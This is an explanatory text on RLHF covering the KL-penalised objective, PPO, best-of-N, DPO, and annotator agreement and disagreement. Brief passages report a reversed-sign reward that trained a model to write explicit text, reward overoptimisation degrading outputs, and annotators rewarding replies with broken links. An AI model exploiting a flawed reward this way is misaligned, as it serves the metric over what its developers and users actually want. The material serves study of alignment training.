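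The mathematics also gives the policy that would maximise this objective if training could run to the end. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

With β at 0.05, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the relative odds of an output by e^20, or about 485 million. If random label errors shrink that advantage to 0.47, the factor falls to about 12,000. So the same β keeps the policy closer to its starting point when labels are noisier.

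In practice, training stops well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues compared their policies with the optimum in an artificial task and found a significant gap after two million continuations, though longer training largely closed it.

The formula also helps explain the 2019 accident in which a reversed sign trained a model to write only sexually explicit text. Reversing the reward changes the factor to e^(−r/β), so the outputs that annotators would rate worst gain the most. As long as the KL penalty still works as a penalty, the starting model's probabilities keep the text fluent. Training raises whatever reward it is given, so nothing in the procedure itself distinguishes a reversed reward from the intended one.

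### How PPO changes the policy

PPO moves the policy towards this objective in small steps. The policy first writes a batch of summaries (256 for the larger 2020 model). The reward model then scores each complete summary, but not the individual words.

The algorithm must then work out which words contributed to the reward. At each token, another network, the value function, estimates the final reward. PPO makes a summary's tokens more probable if the reward is higher than this estimate, and less probable if it is lower. It also limits how far one round of updates can shift those probabilities, because the scores apply to text the policy wrote before the update.

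Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks so that updates to the value function could not damage the policy's language ability early in training, and they obtained higher rewards. They initialised the value function as a copy of the reward model.

Reinforcement learning requires memory for the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value function. It also took about 320 GPU-days of computing time for the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser.

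### Repairing lost abilities

InstructGPT's first policies followed instructions better than GPT-3 but did worse on several standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this kind of loss an "alignment tax" and worried that it would encourage people to keep using less well-behaved models that scored higher.

They repaired much of the damage by mixing the original pretraining task into reinforcement learning. The new objective adds a third term:

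average of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z) over pretraining texts z

The added term rewards the policy for giving high probability to text like GPT-3's training data. The team set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy generated. They called the result PPO-ptx, and this is the version they named InstructGPT. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt.

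| Test | GPT-3 | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that require reasoning over a passage, often with numbers | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Adding the pretraining term hardly changed annotators' preferences, but it recovered only part of the performance lost on DROP. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO alone 13.1, and PPO with the pretraining term 15.2. The model trained only to imitate demonstrations scored 15.8, which suggests that reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the loss.

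The pretraining term lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Automatic judges rated 75% of the largest PPO model's answers both true and informative without the term, and 69% with it. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 52% to 29%.

Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy with the 1.3-billion-parameter model: a stronger KL penalty on its distance from GPT-3 itself, which had the lost abilities. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. The recovery was probably incomplete because the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customers' prompts. It does not directly penalise changes in how the model handles a passage from a reading test or a sentence in French. The pretraining texts cover a far wider range of language than those prompts.

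### Choosing among N outputs

Best-of-N sampling generates N outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to the imitation-trained model, with N between 8 and 512, to produce some of the summaries that annotators then compared.

Picking the top scorer still changes which summaries come out, so the procedure has a KL divergence from the original model:

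KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the share of the model's outputs that score below a given output. Best-of-N is N·u^(N−1) times as likely as a single draw from the model to produce that output, because the other N − 1 draws must all score lower. The logarithm of this ratio is log N + (N − 1) log u. For the best of N draws, log u averages −1/N, which gives the formula, as long as no two outputs tie.

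The distance grows slowly with N, from 1.2 nats for N = 8 to 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.2 for N = 512. Reaching the 14 nats of the final summariser would take about 3.3 million summaries per post.

PPO's larger KL divergence from the starting model does not make it correspondingly more effective. When Stiennon and colleagues compared policies with the same average reward, annotators judged the two methods' outputs to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from the starting model. Some of that movement evidently did not increase reward. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing runs of the same method but misleading for comparing the two methods.

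The choice between best-of-N and PPO depends partly on compute. Best-of-N needs no further training and is easy to set up, but the model has to generate N outputs for every request. PPO takes a lot of compute to train, after which the model generates only one output per request. With either method, continuing to push the reward higher eventually makes the outputs worse.

### Training without a reward model

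Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the formula for the best possible policy given above. If a reward determines a best policy, the calculation also works backwards, and a policy reveals the reward for which it would be best:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

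Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is practically impossible to compute, because it runs over every text the model could write. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. The loss for one comparison is then:

−log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

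This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores, which is why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model".

At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen summary twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable. The difference between the logarithms is then log 4, or 1.39, which gives an implied reward gap of 0.14. The predicted preference for the chosen summary rises to 53%, and the loss falls to 0.63. For the predicted preference to reach 73%, the ratio of the chosen summary's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow by a factor of about 22,000. As with PPO, β determines how far the policy moves for a given strength of preference.

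To train a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a developer needs only the comparisons, the policy and a fixed copy of the starting model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, likens DPO to supervised learning and notes that it avoids the harm a poorly trained reward model can do. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and more stable training. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat existing methods, including PPO, with almost no tuning.

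The equivalence is exact only in theory, where training reaches the optimum and the comparisons cover everything the policy might write. Basic DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of outputs, whereas PPO trains it on scores for its own latest outputs. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well a DPO policy handles prompts unlike its training data, compared with a policy trained on an explicit reward model. They also asked whether DPO could overoptimise, and thought a slight decline late in one of their experiments might be an example.

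DPO does not improve the comparisons it trains on. Reversed labels shrink its implied rewards just as they shrink a reward model's scores, and the policy directly learns any habit that annotators share. DPO also leaves developers without a separate reward model to inspect with role-reversed summaries or use for best-of-N sampling, although they can compute implied rewards from the policy.

By 2025 DPO was established enough to have a survey of its own and a place beside RLHF in a textbook. It has not displaced RLHF, on which most providers still depended heavily in 2026, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*

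## How often do annotators agree, and how is agreement measured?

Wrong labels shrink the reward gaps that a model learns, so researchers need some idea of how many labels are wrong. Because there are no correct answers to check preferences against, researchers give the same comparison to two or more people and measure how often those people agree.

### The raw agreement rate

The agreement rate between two judges is the share of comparisons on which they make the same choice. When there are more judges, researchers can average over every pair. Stiennon and colleagues published one comparison, between two summaries of a post about shopping for a wedding dress, in which four annotators chose summary A and three chose summary B. Seven annotators form 21 pairs, of which six agree on A and three agree on B, so the agreement rate is 9 out of 21, or 43%.

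What a rate means depends on the number of options. Two people who guess will pick the same one of two summaries half the time, but the same one of four only a quarter of the time. Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four outputs and agreed with each other about 60% of the time. The researchers of the 2020 study chose between two and agreed 73% of the time. To compare these figures, subtract the rate expected from guessing and divide by the largest possible improvement on it:

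Four options: (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47

Two options: (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

The two groups of researchers were thus about equally consistent, although their raw rates differ by 13 points.

Agreement also depends on which summaries are compared. In the 2020 data, the least proficient annotators agreed with researchers on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same feedback-trained policy. The most proficient annotators agreed with researchers on about 85% of the easiest comparisons, which were between a reference summary and one from the imitation-trained model. Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons on which the annotator or the researcher had no preference, which removes many close calls and so probably raises the agreement rate.

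### Correcting for chance

Three common statistics, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC, have the same form as the calculation above:

(Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The statistics differ in how they estimate Aₑ.

Cohen's kappa estimates how often two judges would agree by chance, based on how often each gives each answer. If both answer "no" 90% of the time and "yes" 10% of the time, they would match by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items.

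Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement between judges (Dₒ) with the disagreement expected if answers were drawn at random from all the judges' answers (Dₑ). It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ. It works with any number of judges, even if some skip items, and on a rating scale it can count a difference of three points as worse than a difference of one.

Gwet's AC sets chance agreement (Aₑ) low when one answer dominates. For a yes-or-no question, Aₑ is 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of "yes" answers. In the example where both judges answer "no" 90% of the time, Aₑ is 18%. The AC1 version treats all disagreements alike, while AC2 gives partial credit for near misses on a scale.

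These differences can be large. Suppose two annotators check summaries for invented facts. Suppose also that each is right 95% of the time, whether or not a summary contains an invented fact, and that their errors are independent. They will then agree on 90.5% of summaries, no matter how common invented facts are.

| Share of summaries with an invented fact | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
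|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Krippendorff's alpha would be almost the same as kappa here. Kappa falls even though the annotators are just as skilled, so it is misleading for comparing annotators who worked on different data. But its fall reflects a real problem that the raw rate and AC1 don't show. When inventions are rare, one annotator flags only half of the summaries that the other flags.

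For choices between two outputs, the choice of statistic matters much less. If software shows the outputs in random order, each annotator picks the one on the left about half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50% under all three methods, so each gives a score of about twice the raw agreement rate, minus one.

Agreement on ratings is harder to interpret. Suppose two annotators use a 5-point scale but each toss a coin to give every answer a 4 or a 5. Alpha is about 0, because their scores contain no shared information about which answers are better. AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.94, because those weights give scores one point apart 15/16 of full credit. Both values are correct, since AC2 depends on how close the scores are, while alpha depends on whether they consistently distinguish between answers. A reward model has to make that distinction, so a high AC2 is weak evidence that ratings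 will be useful for training one.

*Llama 2*, Meta's report on its 2023 models, nevertheless adopted Gwet's AC1 and AC2 as the most stable measures of agreement, with three annotators judging each comparison. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) used AC2 for 1-to-5 ratings of a conversational assistant's accuracy, comprehensibility and ability to satisfy users. The AC2 values ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 and averaged 0.72. Readers would need to know the spread of the ratings to convert that average into a kappa or compare it with the 0.46 for choices between two summaries.

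Some studies report a correlation instead. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used Spearman correlation, which compares how two people rank outputs. If one annotator scored every output two points lower than another, their scores would still correlate perfectly. Human raters in this study agreed most on image generation, the only task with an external target, and less on two open-ended tasks.

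### Rates in the main studies

The early OpenAI studies and Anthropic's first large preference dataset all report raw agreement rates. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had annotators chat with a model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. The last column of the table corrects for agreement due to uniform guessing, as in the calculation above.

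| Project | Who agreed with whom | Options | Raw rate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, Reddit summaries | Researchers with each other | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| | Annotators with each other | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Researchers with annotators | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| OpenAI 2019, positive continuations | Researchers with each other | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| | Annotators with each other | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
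| | Researchers with annotators | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
| OpenAI 2020, summaries from one 1.3-billion-parameter model | Researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| | Researchers with annotators | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| OpenAI 2020, all training comparisons | Annotators with each other | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI 2020, comparisons discussed beforehand | Researchers with each other | 2 | about 95% | 0.90 |
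| InstructGPT 2022 | Training annotators with each other | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Held-out annotators with each other | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic 2022, assistant replies | Researchers with annotators | 2 | about 63% | 0.26 |

The 2019 paper contradicts itself on two of these figures. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues say they agreed with annotators 46% of the time on summaries and 38% of the time on positive continuations. Their appendix gives the same numbers as the rates at which annotators agreed with each other. The table above follows the appendix, which includes margins of error and describes the sample of 100 questions, each answered by five annotators and then by two researchers.

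Whichever version is right, the researchers agreed with each other much more than with the annotators. If the appendix is right, annotators judging summaries also agreed with each other more than with the researchers. A standard shared among annotators, such as a preference for copied sentences, would explain this, but the 8-point gap is not much larger than the margins of error.

By 2020 the annotators agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other, but the standard errors of 2 and 4 points are too large to show that they agreed more often. Closer supervision probably explains much of the improvement since 2019, although the models had changed too and the new rate leaves out ties. The 95% agreement on discussed comparisons suggests that researchers could settle most of their disagreements by talking, either because one had missed something or because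 one gave way. Because of that discussion, the 95% does not measure independent judgement.

Screening did not make InstructGPT's annotators more consistent with each other. Ouyang and colleagues hired the held-out group through the same companies but did not give it the screening test, and its members agreed with each other almost 5 percentage points more often than the screened annotators did. The test had selected people partly for agreement with the researchers and for sensitivity to harmful text, which does not necessarily make them agree with each other on ordinary requests.

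Anthropic's researchers instead recruited mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and largely let annotators decide what counted as helpful or harmful. They spot-checked annotators' writing, expecting good writers to be good judges, and did not filter anyone by agreement. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They measured agreement only afterwards, on about 320 comparisons, and called the result poor. The dataset already excluded comparisons where annotators had marked the weakest available preference, so near-ties explain only part of the low rate. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

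More recent studies of ratings also find modest agreement. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 people recruited online rated 900 assistant responses, with about five ratings per response. Alpha between each person and the average of the others was 0.32. Experts do not always agree much more closely. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts rated replies to people in distress, and their median alpha was 0.53 for empathy, 0.49 for relevance and 0.28 for fluency. Alpha for fluency would be low if nearly all the replies were fluent, for the same reason that kappa is low when invented facts are rare.

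### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate of 72% does not mean that 28% of labels are wrong, because a disagreement between two people requires only one of them to be mistaken. Suppose that each comparison has one right answer, that every judge finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)², so p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

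With A at 0.72, p is 0.83. Each label would then be wrong about 17% of the time.

Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three annotators is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 92%. The majority's agreement with a researcher rises less than its accuracy does, because the researcher is also wrong 17% of the time.

| Annotators voting | Majority is right | Agreement with one equally accurate researcher |
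|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 72% |
| 3 | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 96% | 81% |
| Very many | 100% | 83% |

Stiennon and colleagues tested the prediction for three annotators on the part of their training data that enough people had judged. Taking the most common choice of the three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

This supports the calculation but does not prove its assumptions. One of them, that all comparisons are equally hard, is false, as the range from 65% to 85% shows. If annotators were instead unanimous on 44% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 56%, they would still agree 72% of the time, but voting would not raise their agreement with a researcher. Voting did raise it, which implies that many disagreements were slips that other annotators could correct. The remaining disagreements may include some in which neither person was wrong.

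Other figures from the same study fit less well. On summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation-trained model, annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time, researchers with each other 73%, and annotators with researchers 77%. If errors were independent, the rate between the groups should be between 69% and 73%. Sampling error may explain the mismatch, or each group may have judged a somewhat different set of pairs. The 83% estimate of annotators' accuracy is therefore rough.

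The calculation also counts an error as a correct answer when researchers and annotators both make it. If they all prefer a summary because they missed the same false statement, both the agreement rate and the estimated accuracy go up.

### One label or several

A fixed budget pays for only a third as many comparisons if each one gets three labels, so training on single labels can make sense even if three annotators are more accurate than one.

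Random errors make it harder to detect a slight preference, such as one for summaries that include the poster's question. If each label is correct with probability p, errors multiply the measured preference by 2p − 1, and the number of comparisons needed grows with 1/(2p − 1)². Single labels that are 83% accurate require about 2.3 times as many comparisons as perfect labels would. Majority votes of three such labels require only 1.4 times as many comparisons, but each vote takes three labels, so the total is 4.2 labels for every perfect one. Single labels therefore provide nearly twice as much information for the same labelling budget. This assumes that new comparisons are cheap to produce, as they are when a model writes the summaries and Reddit supplies the posts.

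Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected one label per comparison so that they could label as many comparisons as possible. Training a reward model already does some of the averaging that repeated labels would provide, because it fits one set of parameters to thousands of similar choices by different people. Repeated labels make more sense when suitable prompts are scarce or need a specialist to write them.

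Measuring agreement also requires repeated labels, so Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five annotators. Their final evaluations used the majority vote of three annotators, so the win rates are not comparable with rates based on individual choices. For example, their new model for descriptive continuations won 86% of comparisons by majority vote. If all the comparisons were equally clear, that result would arise if each annotator preferred the new model about 76% of the time.

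### How accurate can a reward model appear?

Because annotators disagree, even a perfect reward model cannot predict all their choices. The agreement rate limits how accurate such a model can be, but it is not itself the maximum accuracy.

At 72% agreement between annotators, the highest rate at which a model can match a random annotator is between 72% and 83%, depending on the mixture of easy and hard comparisons. It is 83% if every comparison has a favoured output that 83% of annotators choose, since the model can always pick that output. It is 72% if annotators are unanimous on 44% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest.

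InstructGPT's reward models were at the bottom of this range. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained models on data from four of them and tested on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups, almost exactly the rate at which those annotators agreed with each other, and 69.6% of the choices made by annotators in the group left out. So the models had learned mostly what annotators had in common, plus a little that was specific to the people in the training data. Their accuracy might still have had room to improve by up to about 10 points.

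A reward model can agree with researchers at least as often as the annotators whose choices it was trained on. In Anthropic's sample, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. In the 2020 study, the larger reward model agreed with researchers 78% of the time, about the same as individual annotators did on the same pairs. A likely explanation is that training on many people's choices averages out their individual mistakes.

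The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy falls as the models being judged improve. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, annotators agreed only about 60% of the time (standard error 6 points). At 60% agreement the ceiling is between 60% and 72%, and the reward model scored 62%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reward models were also less accurate on pairs in which both replies had high scores. A reward model that scores 75% on an old set of comparisons and 65% on a new one has therefore not necessarily become worse.

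### Why removing weak labels did not help in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues kept low-confidence labels because their reward model was less accurate without them. Leaving out annotators who agreed less with the researchers did not help either.

Simple arithmetic makes this less surprising. Suppose most labels are 83% accurate, and training gives every label the same weight. Adding a few less accurate labels provides some signal but dilutes the better labels. The signal outweighs the dilution if the weaker labels' margin above 50% is more than half that of the others, which here means an accuracy above about 67%. An annotator with 67% accuracy would agree with an 83%-accurate researcher about 61% of the time. In the 2020 project, even the least proficient annotators agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. The team had also dismissed its weakest performers, so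 few of the remaining annotators were likely to be so inaccurate that removing their labels would help.

Agreement rates are an imprecise way to find weak annotators. If an annotator's true agreement with the researchers is 73%, the rate measured on a shared set of 100 comparisons has a standard error of more than 4 points. Filtering on this rate will remove some good annotators who were unlucky, along with all their work.

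Low annotator confidence can also be informative, because it often means that two summaries are about equally good. A reward model needs such pairs to learn when scores should be close. Without them, it may learn score gaps that are too large.

This result comes from one project with closely supervised annotators, and filtering might help where annotators are careless or dishonest. Later datasets have filtered more heavily. For NVIDIA's 2025 dataset, Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest of up to five judgements per item. This raises agreement whether or not it improves the labels. If five people each chose between two outputs by tossing a coin, at least three would always make the same choice, so keeping the closest three would always produce 100% agreement. NVIDIA's finer scale reduces this effect but does not remove it. To find out whether filtering helps, researchers have to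 train reward models on both the filtered and unfiltered data, as the 2020 team did.

### Agreement and validity

Agreement measures reliability (whether different people give the same answer), not validity (whether the answer reflects the quality researchers want to measure). A dataset with low reliability can still be useful. Agreement in Anthropic's sample was 63%, but a reward model trained on Anthropic's data chose the better response in 86% of a separate set of comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research team had reported an average human score of 75% on that set.

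High reliability does not make labels valid. Anthropic's researchers told annotators that "lying isn't helpful", yet annotators often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Annotators who never click the links will agree about such a reply, and a majority vote among a hundred of them will be no more accurate.

Checking validity requires looking at the outputs and at the reasons for annotators' choices. In 2019, annotators preferred even the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary, so researchers suspected that they were checking for copied text as a shortcut. Stiennon and colleagues found the same preference in 2020 and investigated it. Among 143 articles, they found 20 for which annotators had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary on a 7-point scale. In 13 of those 20, the reference summary left out a key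 point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the annotators' judgements were reasonable and that the reference summaries were at fault.

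## Why do annotators disagree, and what should training do about it?

How training should treat a disagreement depends on its cause, which the record of a comparison doesn't include. A majority vote corrects an annotator who clicked on the wrong summary, but when some annotators want a short answer and others a thorough one, it only records what most of them prefer.

### Six causes

The simplest reason annotators disagree is carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an example in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies. One annotator gave the same reply, which only repeated the user's message, 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another.

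Annotators may also disagree because the task is unclear. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program), a request that two responses read in different but fair ways. One described itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other displayed the program's command prompt and asked what to do next.

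Annotators who understand a task the same way may still weight the criteria differently. In a summary of the beach post, one annotator may think it more important to mention that this is the young man's first ever date, and another to say when he met the girl.

Annotators may also understand a criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If the young man asked a chatbot for advice, the first might favour facts about the beach, the second reassurance and the third a packing list.

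Other disagreements come from values. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, models were asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One replied that there are none, and another listed some. Annotators who understand both replies may still disagree about which is better.

Finally, an annotator may have no preference. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

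| Cause | Would the annotator answer the same way again? | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often not | More labels, or better checks on annotators |
| Unclear task | Only if they read it the same way | A clearer request, or a model that asks |
| Different weights | Usually | Written priorities |
| Different readings of a word | Usually | A definition |
| Different values | Usually | A decision about whose values to follow |
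| No preference | Only by chance | Recording a tie |

### What divides annotators in practice

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets for which they had every annotator's judgement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four judgements each. HelpSteer2, from NVIDIA, has about 12,000 pairs, with helpfulness scores from three to five people. The researchers called a pair divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

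They then read 100 pairs that had divided annotators from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause | Example of a request | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Is gold or silver better for a gift necklace? (356 words against 53) | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | Compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
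| Unclear request | Pretend to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Error in a response | A question about an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal against another | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
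| Compliance against refusal | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A sum in eccentric spelling | 4% | 4% |

Some of MultiPref's prompts came from an Anthropic dataset of harmful requests, which helps explain why refusals divided its annotators so much more often.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the researchers inferred the causes by reading the responses. They could see differences in length this way but not an annotator's moment of inattention, which none of the ten categories covers. The "error" category refers to mistakes in a response, which one annotator may notice and another miss. Also, when three researchers independently sorted a further 50 pairs from each dataset, their chance-corrected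 agreement was only about 0.6.

Carelessness contributed to disagreement in the 2020 summarisation study, where a vote of three annotators matched the researchers more often than a single annotator. But the researchers had trained their annotators to follow one standard and limited summaries to 48 tokens. That left little room for disputes about length and layout, which are among the most common causes of disagreement in the table.

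### How reward models score divided pairs

Ideally, a reward model scores two responses far apart when nearly everyone prefers one of them, and close together when people are split. Zhang and colleagues trained several models to test this. One was trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.22 when they were divided and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. The gap was only slightly smaller for divided pairs than for agreed ones.

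The researchers also tested whether a small gap between scores could identify the pairs that strongly divided annotators. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. Guessing would give 0.5. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's vote instead of the majority vote.

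In principle, a reward model trained on every vote should give equal scores to two responses that split opinion evenly. But it has to predict scores for pairs it has never seen, from features such as length and layout. More annotators like long, well-organised responses overall, which is probably why such a response scores higher even in a pair where half of them found it tedious.

### Does every answer express a preference?

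When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, Zhang and colleagues treat the disagreement as a conflict between real preferences, but Ghafouri and colleagues question whether the annotators have such preferences at all. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later.

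They divide annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference, and they would exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is a judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with the wording. It carries some information, but they advise using it cautiously and asking better questions in future. A measurement artefact results from a fault in the process, such as a misread task, and they recommend a better task or better screening to address it. They would use only genuine preferences, which are reasonably stable, as an ordinary training signal.

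The researchers propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart. An annotator can judge the same item twice, judge the same content in different words, compare the same two responses in the opposite order, or judge several items that involve the same value. None of these tests would expose someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that person would be consistent while measuring something other than what the researchers intended. Interviews or statistical comparisons between groups might reveal this.

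The researchers could run only the first two tests on existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which one annotator had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Forty-four of these inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers classed 57% of the 44 as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artefacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences. These percentages describe only these inconsistent cases, and they depend on the researchers' view of whether the content gave an annotator anything to have a preference about.

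The test of wording used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts had the same meaning, 17% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in more technical language. The analysis covered only seven pairs of prompts, three of which were equivalent in meaning.

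The less consistent half of annotators gave prompts harmfulness scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the verdicts instead of averaging out. But the scale may explain some of the effect. An annotator who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, while one who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Removing inconsistent annotators would then also remove people who see less harm. The result shows that the choice of filter can change many verdicts, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. The researchers leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

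The researchers reject inattention as the full explanation because the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and answered clear items consistently. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not avoid it by selecting annotators for those traits.

### How far this applies to summaries

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. Many comparisons of summaries have a clearly better option. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for pairs in the 2020 data that many people had judged. In one pair, all 22 annotators preferred a summary that said the writer was dating a married man who was separated but still living with his wife, and that none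 of her friends supported her. The rejected summary left out the separation and included a confusing sentence about what friends see when they look at her.

Annotators can also judge a summary against the source post and a written standard, but they have no such basis for judging a greeting. When the 2020 researchers discussed their own disagreements about summaries, they settled most of them.

Consistency also depends on whether annotators rate responses or compare them. An annotator who feels generous one day may add 20 points to every rating without changing which of two responses they prefer, so inconsistent ratings do not imply equally inconsistent comparisons.

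The objection is stronger for close calls. In another pair that Gooding and Mansoor found, 22 annotators split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip across the United States. Both summaries included the question of whether the writer should revisit places from childhood or see new ones, and one also included a question about the best route. An annotator who has to choose between them may well go by whatever detail they happen to notice. Such pairs become more common as models improve, because both summaries are then usually good.

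The 2020 team checked whether annotators' standards drifted by comparing overall preference rates between batches. That comparison could miss changes of mind in opposite directions that cancelled out. Showing annotators some of the same pairs again a few weeks later would be a more direct test.

InstructGPT's data lie somewhere between summaries and value-laden chats. Annotators marked 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as requests for opinions, 6.9% as containing sensitive content and 1.1% as requests for moral judgement. Most of the other prompts included a task that annotators could judge responses against, though it was often open-ended, such as writing a story.

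### When experts disagree

Experts may still disagree about values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with a detailed rubric, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

The intraclass correlation for single ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. This correlation is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between responses, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Scores varied most for responses about hallucinations and suicide, and least for those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the difference was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

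Interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone and was generally lenient if it could not. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed cultural context and said that a chatbot cannot know who is reading.

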